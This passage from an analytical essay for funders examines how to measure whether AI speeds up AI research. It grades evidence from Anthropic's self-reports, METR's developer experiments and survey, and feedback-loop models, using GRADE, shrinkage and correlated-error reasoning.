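By the same arithmetic, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour eightfold to double research effort. The gain could be larger if researchers moved to projects that need more coding and less computing power, or if AI helped them design cheaper experiments. Anyone reporting a productivity gain to a funder should say which of these quantities they mean.

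Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At 180%, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Developers may have saved their work in smaller pieces, started projects they never finished or been held up by testing and review. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

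Some of the missing output could still appear later, and a count of releases does not measure improvements in quality. But the study is a good reason to distrust lines of code as a measure of progress. It is also indirect evidence about AI research, where the finished product is a better model.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic has published figures for several steps of the chain. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the models tend to overrate AI's contribution, or if newer models rate more generously than older ones, some of the increase is not real. Outsiders cannot repeat the ratings to check.

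Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not measure how much faster work gets done. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed workload and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would be finished at most 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or lower if Claude leads projects that staff would otherwise have judged not worth doing.

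Other figures for 2026 vary widely, and they tend to be smaller the closer they are to actual progress:

| Measurement at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | about 80% |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | about 8 times |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity gain | about 4 times |
| Company's estimate of its overall research speed (August) | less than 2 times |
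| Pace of improvement on a benchmark index (October) | 1.9 times |

The figures for lines of code and staff productivity come from Anthropic documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues, who think the productivity figure is very likely too high. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's August estimate. The figures' dates differ by several months, so some of the variation may be real change.

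The last figure comes from METR's investigation, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also depends on which models METR included. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and METR got a higher number by adding models the company had not released. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. An outside team with access to internal data can examine such questions, but METR needed about 11 weeks at the company, and few organisations could get the same access.

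### When AI speeds up its own improvement

If AI does make research faster, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe each step with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input.

The elasticities multiply because each step acts on the result of the one before. Say that a 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 2%, each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to research effort, and each 1% of effort eventually improves algorithms by 0.6%. One trip around the loop turns the original 1% into 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6%. The next trip adds 0.36%, and the gains die out after adding up to 2.5%. If the last elasticity were 1.2, each trip would return more than it received. The condition is

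- return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

When this condition holds, AI progress can accelerate without more staff or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Weakness in one factor can prevent it, so even full automation of research would not be enough if new ideas became harder to find too quickly.

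They assume that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the computing power for training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. That gain is an elasticity of 6.5 in their model's units, so the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

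The estimate of the actual increase uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported and assumes that AI gave no speedup in February 2025. Anthropic's best model had gained 16 points since then, so each point corresponded to a factor of 4^(1/16), or an increase of about 9%. That is below the threshold, and the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate.

But the threshold is very uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. With everything else unchanged, they imply:

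| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, first stage) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models, first stage) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (first stage) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row the threshold falls below 9%, and the conclusion reverses. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above their threshold. So their calculation is weak evidence that the loop was below 1 on average, and weaker evidence that it is below 1 now.

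Measurements of automation offer a second way to estimate what a point is worth. If companies divide their spending efficiently, a point's worth equals the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI for research, multiplied by a number for the value of better models relative to more copies of the same model. Older studies put that number at 0.15 to 0.3. To get above 15%, a company would need to spend more than half of its R&D budget on running AI if the number is 0.3, and even the whole budget would fall just short if it is 0.15. No company has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

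A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a lot. At a strength of 0.6, close to the estimate above, research would eventually move 2.5 times as fast as it would without feedback, if other inputs kept growing as before. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a strength above or below 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a different model and concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop amplifies itself. He also shows that companies that learn from each other could form a self-amplifying system even if no company would be one on its own, so measurements at a single company could miss it.

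Even a self-sustaining loop might stop early or stay narrow. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing use to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. AI could also become much better at tasks with checkable answers, including many in AI research, without improving as fast at other work. METR's results on judgment are early evidence of this.

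### Numbers worth paying for

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they most want from AI companies. The list is a useful guide for a funder because each item would reduce the uncertainty in a particular part of the calculation.

| Unknown quantity | What is known | Cheaper way to learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency since 2024 | Estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year | Estimate the computing power behind recent models |
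| Spending on running AI for research | No public data | Collect confidential industry-wide totals |
| Spending on staff and experiments | Staff grew 2 to 3 times a year | Use public filings and job profiles |
| Whether people can replace computing power | One inconclusive study | Ask research managers |
| What a better model adds to research | Mostly self-reports | Compare older and newer models in an experiment |

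Spending on running AI could be the most informative number for its price. The companies already track their computing costs, and a share below about half would keep the second estimate under the 15% threshold. A foundation can't buy this figure, because only the companies have it and they consider it sensitive. The foundation could pay someone to design a confidential reporting system, as Chan and colleagues recommend to governments, but the grant would produce nothing if the companies refused to take part.

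The survey of managers needs less cooperation. Researchers would ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would be subjective, but the only study of this question so far was inconclusive. An experiment that gave teams random amounts of staff and computing power would be ideal, but Cunningham and colleagues admit it would be expensive.

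They also ask for an experiment to measure the benefit of extra capability. Most experiments so far have compared people who use AI with people who do not, but volunteers willing to work without AI are now hard to find. Researchers could instead give everyone AI and randomly assign each person an older or newer model. If the models were four ECI points apart and each point raised research effort by 9%, the newer model would raise it by 41%. At 15% per point, the increase would be 75%. A moderately sized experiment might distinguish between these two results, though researchers would still have to work out how much of any time saved turns into research effort.

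Some of the people who wrote this list would be natural candidates for the grants. Cunningham works at METR, which also supported the paper financially, and one of his co-authors works at Epoch AI. A funder can easily check their reasons for wanting the data against the formula, but could ask someone without a stake in the work to rank the items by cost.

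## How to grade a weak result

After a funder pays for a measurement, someone has to decide how far to believe it. Medical researchers often face this problem, and many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains the basics. Reviewers rate their certainty in the evidence on a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for imprecision, risk of bias, indirectness, inconsistency between studies, or signs that researchers left some results unpublished.

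Each level of certainty has its own standard wording. In *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a medical review that uses GRADE, a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably" reduces it at moderate certainty and "may" reduce it at low certainty.

GRADE's questions suit research on AI progress better than its labels do. Most studies in the field would be rated low or very low, so the labels would hardly help a funder choose between them. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises against strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence in all but special circumstances, but a funder has to spend its money on something. A research manager can keep the questions and replace the label with a number.

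### A procedure for a single result

1. Write down the question, and the answer that would change the decision.
2. Work out the sampling error, which is the typical error due to chance. It is roughly the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92.
3. List the faults that could bias the result. For each one, guess which way it pushes the answer and by how much, and how uncertain that guess is.
4. Judge how far the effect in the study could differ from the effect that matters for the decision.
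5. Find out how much the answer changes under other reasonable analyses.
6. Consider what results the researchers could have left out.
7. Consider who benefits from the answer.
8. Combine these judgments into a revised estimate or a likelihood ratio.

It is best to grade as much as possible from the study's plan, before looking at the result, because people tend to find more faults in results they dislike. Each fault should count only once. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Core GRADE 4* that some bias checklists include items about imprecision or indirectness, so reviewers may mark a study down twice for the same problem.

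### METR's first experiment

METR's experiments on software developers are a good test of the procedure because METR has published so much about the experiments' faults. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times.

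Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

Whether this result is precise enough depends on the question. GRADE reviewers choose a threshold first and then check whether the interval crosses it. In one review of pneumonia trials, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. That is precise enough for a reviewer who considers preventing 5 deaths per 1,000 an important benefit, but not for one who sets the minimum at 10. METR's estimate of a 19% slowdown has a sampling error of about 9 percentage points, so a manager can't tell from it whether AI slowed these developers by at least 10%. But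 it is fairly clear that they were wrong to think AI had saved them 20%, since −20% is about four sampling errors from +19%.

Other analyses also find a slowdown, though its size varies. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The main analysis corrects for this with the developers' own predictions. Some tasks had not gone through code review by the end of the study, so Becker and colleagues estimated the time that developers would have spent on changes after review. Extreme assumptions about these times give slowdowns of 14% and 23%. Using the length of screen recordings instead of reported times makes almost no difference.

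Results for small subgroups are much less reliable. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, the main AI tool in the study, appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this result and suggested that the study mainly showed how long it takes to learn to use AI well. But a second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including his tasks reduced the group's speedup to roughly zero.

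### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

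*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". The estimate changed by 37 points, from a slowdown to a speedup. The mistake may come from METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to read as a slowdown.

The more serious problem is that developers who disliked working without AI stayed away or withheld tasks. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

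Because these faults mostly hide speedup, METR's estimate is probably a lower bound. GRADE treats such cases similarly. Guyatt and colleagues describe trials in which patients taking the malaria drug primaquine had no more side effects than other patients, although their doctors knew who was taking it. Doctors who know that a patient is on an extra drug are more likely to blame it for symptoms, so any bias would have made primaquine look worse. The reviewers were therefore right not to lower their certainty that it was safe. Likewise, METR's missing tasks don't weaken the evidence that AI saves time, and they give good reason to suspect that it saves more than 4%.

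The size of the bias is harder to judge than its direction. A simple estimate is the share of tasks that are missing multiplied by the extra time AI would have saved on them. If a quarter of the tasks are missing, and AI would have saved 40 points more on those than on the rest, the experiment understates the speedup by 10 points. METR's figure of 30% to 50% can't be used as the share of missing tasks, because it is the share of developers who withheld any.

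TFD (2026), who is outside METR, tried to estimate how much of the speedup selection had hidden, using the published data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found that AI cut time by 6% across the whole sample, and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the data was missing and resembled the tasks and developers with the largest gains. This gave a speedup of about 20%, which would mean that selection hid about 14 percentage points. TFD chose the assumptions to favour a large speedup and did not present the figure as a best guess. The tasks that developers withheld could still be more extreme than any in the sample.

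Other faults could bias the result in either direction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. A manager who cannot tell which direction such faults bias the result should widen her uncertainty but keep the same estimate.

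### Indirectness, omissions and motives

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, 2025) recommends judging indirectness by how likely the effect is to be substantially different in the setting that matters. A substantial difference seems quite likely for METR's first experiment. The developers in it knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say that AI may help much more in small new projects or unfamiliar code. A foundation interested in AI R&D automation also wants to know about researchers at AI companies, who do different work with newer tools.

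Selective reporting can make a set of results nearly useless, even if each study is sound. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive. A reader of the published trials would therefore have seen 48 successes and three failures, when the regulator counted 38 and 36.

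METR looks good on this test. It published an unexpected result and then an experiment that had largely failed, and it released the data from both. The figures AI companies publish about themselves deserve more suspicion, because outsiders don't know what else the companies measured. A manager can ask a grantee to list its measurements in advance and report all of them.

METR's stake is less obvious than a drug company's. It told recruits that it wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research, and evidence of such a speedup would make its work look more urgent. The slowdown in the first experiment went against that interest, which makes it more credible. In the follow-up, METR argued that the true speedup was larger than its data showed. Its explanation predates that result. Becker and colleagues warned in 2025 that heavy users of AI might avoid the study, and one participant had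 told them he probably wouldn't take part again for this reason. This makes it harder for a sceptic to dismiss METR's argument as explaining away a disappointing number.

### Turning the grade into a number

Suppose that before seeing the follow-up, a manager's best guess was that AI cut the time for such tasks by 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. She therefore thought there was about a two-in-three chance that the true effect was between a 40% cut and no change. She then reads that the result for new developers was a 4% cut.

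She should end up somewhere between −20% and −4%. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy result towards what the reader already had reason to expect. If all the errors are roughly normal, the calculation is

- weight on the study = P² / (P² + S² + B²)
- revised estimate = weight × corrected result + (1 − weight) × prior estimate

P is the standard deviation of the prior, S is the sampling error, and B is the standard deviation of any unknown bias. The corrected result is the study's result minus any bias whose size the manager is willing to guess. For new developers, the interval is 24 points wide, so S is about 6.

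If she takes the study at face value, B is zero, the study gets 91% of the weight, and her estimate moves to about −5%. If she thinks unknown faults could easily have shifted the result by 15 points in either direction, the weight falls to 60% and her estimate is about −10%. If she also believes selection hid 10 points of speedup, the corrected result is −14% and her estimate is about −16%.

The differences are even larger for questions that a decision might depend on:

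| How she reads the −4% | Revised estimate | Chance that AI saves at least 20% | Likelihood ratio for "no effect" over "saves 30%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | −20% | 50% | none |
| At face value | −5% | under 1% | over 6,000 |
| With unknown bias | −10% | 22% | 3.5 |
| With unknown bias and 10 hidden points | −16% | 39% | 1.1 |

Taken at face value, the experiment practically rules out a saving of 30%, but after two reasonable allowances for bias, the same data with the same interval are almost no evidence against a saving that large.

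The sampling error matters much less. If METR had collected ten times as many tasks in the same way, S would fall from 6 points to 2. With unknown bias of 15 points, the manager's estimate would change from −10.3% to −9.8%, and the standard deviation of her estimate would fall from 13 points to 12.

The 15 and the 10 are guesses. Guyatt and colleagues admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias, and that nobody is likely to find out. But a reader who takes the −4% at face value is also guessing, because she assumes the bias is exactly zero. Labels don't avoid guesswork either. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that rated a study as high risk for a single serious fault and another that required three. If a manager writes down "15 points", a colleague can at least argue for 5 or 25.

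Her prior also matters more once she allows for bias. If they took the result at face value, someone who had expected AI to save no time would end up at −4%, and someone who had expected it to save 40% would end up at −7%. With both allowances for bias, they would end up at −8% and −24%. Colleagues with such different priors should report both numbers.

If the decision concerns a different group, such as researchers at an AI company, indirectness adds another variance to the bottom of the formula. Suppose the manager has the same prior for that group and thinks their speedup could easily differ from that of METR's developers by 20 points. The study's weight then drops to 38%, and the standard deviation of her uncertainty falls only from 20 points to 16.

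### Surveys and counts of code

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording, and 3 times as fast. METR expects speed to increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard their project doesn't really need.

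With 349 answers, sampling error is a minor concern. The survey's main weakness is that people judge their own speedup poorly. In the first experiment, developers' estimates were about 40 points too favourable to AI. METR's own staff, who know about that finding, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at the claims of seven people who reported gains of 10 times or more. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of people invited by email responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

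Comparing the survey with METR's first experiment gives a rough estimate of how much people exaggerate. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. The experiment covered that period and found a 19% slowdown, or about 0.84 times normal speed. If people overstate today's gains by the same factor, the survey's median of 2 times for March 2026 becomes about 1.3. This correction is crude, because the two groups did different work and the survey asked about value rather than speed, but it is more useful to a funder than only noting that self-reports are unreliable.

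Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code per person. Kwa (2026) estimated what this implies about the total output of the company's researchers. In his simplest model, the gain is

- U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.8. Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other kinds of research work, and the answer usually stayed within 3% of that figure.

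That stability offers limited reassurance, because other assumptions affect the gain far more. Kwa set β at one half after asking people what seemed reasonable, and said a more thorough analysis should vary it. A β of 0.3 gives a gain of 1.9, and a β of 0.7 gives 4.3. AI may also write longer code to do the same job. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the interval ran from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. He says some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

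Epoch AI also started from finished code and used AI models to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. It calls the result an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. A manager should therefore adjust this estimate down, but adjust METR's −4% towards a larger saving.

### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage also protects a funder from the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. When a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased. This happens because an option is likely to rank first partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

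Suppose the invented foundation receives ten proposals, each really worth 3 units ($300,000) to it. Its staff estimate each value with a standard error of 2 units. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 6.1 units. If the foundation funds that proposal at a cost of 4 units, it will expect to gain about 2 units but will actually lose 1.

The remedy is to shrink every estimate before ranking them. Vague estimates shrink more than precise ones, so this can change which proposal wins. Say that proposals like these are worth 3 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2:

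| Proposal | Staff's estimate | Standard error | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 units | 4 | 4.0 units |
| B | 6 units | 1 | 5.4 units |

Proposal A looks better at first because the staff know so little about it, but the foundation should choose B. It could base the average in the calculation on what its past grants turned out to be worth, since applicants' predictions are likely to be too high.

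The curse also affects readers. Someone who looks through METR's subgroups and quotes the one with the largest speedup is likely to pick a lucky one, as with the developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours. To deal with this, TFD estimated the effect for each developer in the follow-up with a statistical model that pulls individual estimates towards the average. Even then, the largest speedup was 25%, compared with the model's average of 7%.

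### What the failed experiment taught

METR's follow-up did not measure the speedup well, but it still gives a manager useful evidence that developers value AI tools. Developers turned down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of it without AI. This is harder to dismiss than a survey answer because refusing cost them money. It doesn't prove that AI makes them faster, since they may just find the work more pleasant with it. In the first experiment, AI slowed developers down, and most of them kept using Cursor afterward.

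The experiment also showed which parts of the design no longer work. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that people are more willing to follow the rules. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding tasks but make the work less realistic. Or it could choose at random which developers can use AI for all of their tasks. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

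Higher pay would be expensive but might be worth it. If the follow-up's tasks averaged two hours, like those in the first experiment, METR paid developers about $80,000 for 800 tasks and would have paid $240,000 at the old rate. METR thinks developers' enthusiasm for AI was the main reason for the selection, so the extra money would have solved only part of the problem. But if a better design reduced the unknown bias from 15 points to 5, the manager's remaining uncertainty would fall from 13 points to about 7. Ten times as many tasks under the old design would reduce it far less.

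## How far several weak results add up

A foundation usually has several weak results to consider when it makes a decision. It may have read an experiment, two surveys and several forecasts, each of which justifies only a small change in its views. Together they could justify a large change or almost none, depending on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

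If the errors of several studies are independent, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. Five results with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which would raise the foundation's probability of fast progress from 30% to 76%. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) adds the logarithms of the ratios instead, which gives the same result. It takes eight results with a ratio of 1.5 to match one with a ratio of 20.

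Two studies have independent errors if someone who already knew whether progress was fast would learn nothing about one study's result from the other's. Accurate studies with independent errors will still usually agree, because both results depend on whether progress was fast.

The figure of 7.6 also applies only if all five results agree. When every study is right 60% of the time, a "slow" result cancels a "fast" one, so a three-to-two split is no stronger evidence than a single result. If progress is fast, all five studies will find that it is only 8% of the time. The majority of 25 independent studies would be right about 85% of the time, but the studies would cost $7.5 million at $300,000 each.

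### The effective number of studies

Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity. Each has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. When a reader adds up the estimates, the errors contribute n × s² on their own and r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives

- variance of the average = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent studies would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of studies, which is how many independent studies the correlated ones are worth:

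- effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 2 studies | 5 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
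| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between studies, ten studies are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of studies is worth more than 2. Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein also describe it as surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little (*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, 1991).

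The effective number of independent results can also correct a combined likelihood ratio. If the errors are roughly normal, five results with ratios of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent results, so their combined ratio is 1.5 to the power of 1.7, or about 2.0. The foundation's probability then rises to 46%, rather than the 76% it would reach if the results were independent. Even an unlimited number of such results, all favoring "fast", would raise it only to 49%.

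Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes an experiment in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages it would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other researchers found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. If the errors of the 13 people at *Time* were also correlated at 0.60, their forecasts together would provide as much information as those of 1.6 independent forecasters.

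But a correlation between answers is a poor measure of shared error, since perfect forecasters would agree completely. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated tests of a machine-learning model. It similarly warns against using the correlation between test scores in place of the correlation between errors unless someone has established how the two are related.

### Two studies that may be wrong together

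In the foundation's example, the fast plan is worth 100 units if progress is fast and 20 if it is slow, while the slow plan is worth 40 and 60. The foundation should therefore switch to the fast plan once its probability of fast progress exceeds 40%. Two studies that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, are worth 2.0 units to the foundation, because it switches if both come out "fast".

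Now let their errors have a correlation of r. One way to picture this is that the second study has a probability r of merely repeating the first study's result, perhaps because it uses the same data, and is otherwise independent. The probability that both come out "fast" is then 0.36 + 0.24r if progress is fast and 0.16 + 0.24r if it is slow. Switching gains 60 units if progress is fast and loses 40 if it is slow, so

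- value of the pair = 0.3 × 60 × (0.36 + 0.24r) − 0.7 × 40 × (0.16 + 0.24r) = 2.0 − 2.4r

If the two studies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair is worth 0.8 units. Shared errors make the studies agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Both come out "fast" in 34 cases out of 100, compared with 22 if the errors were independent, but the foundation's probability then rises only to 42% instead of 49%. Above a correlation of about 0.83 the pair is worth nothing, because even two "fast" results would leave the foundation's probability below 40%.

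Correlation between studies also affects whether the foundation should buy a second one, which costs 3 units. After one 60% study has come out "fast", a second study is worth 4.3 units to the foundation if it is independent of the first, but only 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5. The foundation should pay for the second study only if it thinks the correlation is below about 0.26, so it needs to know how that study's data and methods differ from the first's.

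### Where AI evidence shares errors

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the same series, METR's time horizons. Suppose that because of an error in the human completion times for long tasks, the horizon appears to double every four months when it really doubles every five. A forecaster who thinks automated AI research is ten doublings away will expect it in 40 months instead of 50. Other forecasters may choose different thresholds, and averaging their dates will smooth out those differences, but every predicted wait will still be a fifth too short.

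Benchmarks can share a weakness too. Most of them consist of tasks with answers that a computer can check. If progress on such tasks does not carry over to real research, then coding, mathematics and hacking scores will all mislead readers in the same direction. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks reduces the effect of oddities in any one of them, but not of this shared weakness. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly argue that when successes come from the same model, shortcut or contaminated test data, more of them eventually add little evidence.

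Experts on AI read the same papers and read one another. Broomell and Budescu quote earlier researchers who attributed agreement between experts to similar training, shared data, similar methods and open discussion. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives examples of forecasters moving together. On Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years, and timelines in a large survey of AI researchers shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Real news should move everybody, so these shifts are not in themselves a sign of error. But a reader who has already accounted for the news should not count each revised forecast as further confirmation of it.

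A company's reports about itself come from one source, and a single change can raise several of the figures at once. When Anthropic's staff give Claude more of their coding, the share of code it writes rises, and lines of code per engineer and the staff's estimates of their own productivity probably rise too. All three could rise without research getting much faster. Outside estimates often start from the same figures. Kwa used the company's eightfold increase in code, and Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported, so neither estimate is an independent check on Anthropic's figures.

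Nobody can measure the correlation of errors from a handful of studies. A funder can still make a rough allowance by sorting results into groups that could fail for the same reason. Suppose the foundation has ten results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5:

| Results | Guess at correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Six forecasts from the same data series | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Three surveys of staff | 0.5 | 1.5 |
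| One experiment | none | 1 |

The ten results are equivalent to 3.7 independent ones if the groups have nothing in common. Their combined ratio is about 4.5, which raises the foundation's probability to 66%. Multiplying all ten ratios as if the results were independent would give a ratio of 58 and a probability of 96%. The correlations are guesses, but they are much more plausible than the assumption that the results are independent.

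### Studies with different faults

Triangulation means answering one question with several studies whose biases differ in cause and direction. If the studies agree, a single fault is unlikely to explain the agreement. If they disagree, the true value may lie between their results.

A less precise study can improve an average more than a precise one if its errors are less correlated with those of the other studies. Suppose a first study has a typical error of 10 points. Averaging it with an equally precise study whose errors have a 0.8 correlation with the first study's reduces the typical error to 9.5 points. Averaging it instead with an independent study that has a typical error of 15 points reduces it to 9.0. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result by Robin Hogarth, who showed that it is better to add experts who lower the average correlation in a group than to add the most accurate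 ones.

The question of whether AI is speeding up AI research shows how triangulation works with real evidence:

| Evidence | Finding | Probable bias | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's follow-up experiment (new developers) | Tasks take 4% less time | Too low | People who rely on AI stayed away |
| METR's survey of technical workers | Work is 1.4 to 2 times as valuable | Too high | People overrate their own speedup |
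| METR's benchmark index at Anthropic | Models improve 1.9 times as fast | Probably too high | Tasks are easy to check, and earlier progress may have been unusually slow |
| OpenAI's data on its own research tasks | AI's time horizon grows more slowly than METR's trend | Unclear | Only four months of data |

In the experiment, work took 4% less time, which means it went about 1.04 times as fast. If METR is right that the experiment understates the gain and the survey overstates it, the gain for this kind of work is probably between the experiment's 1.04 times and the survey's 2 times. This range is approximate, because the survey came later, its respondents estimated value rather than speed, and the experiment's interval includes a slowdown.

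Neither study covers researchers at AI companies, which is why the benchmark index is useful. Staff cannot inflate it by overrating their productivity, and it does not require anybody to work without AI. Its faults are mostly unrelated to those of the survey or the experiment, so the three together make it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The size of the speedup is much less certain. Anthropic's estimate of less than 2 times agrees with METR's, but METR worked from the company's internal data, so the agreement adds little evidence. OpenAI's figures are a reason for caution about other companies.

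Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. A combination can also show something that no single metric does. In their example, a company uses AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research. Either change alone might be harmless, but both together could be a serious concern.

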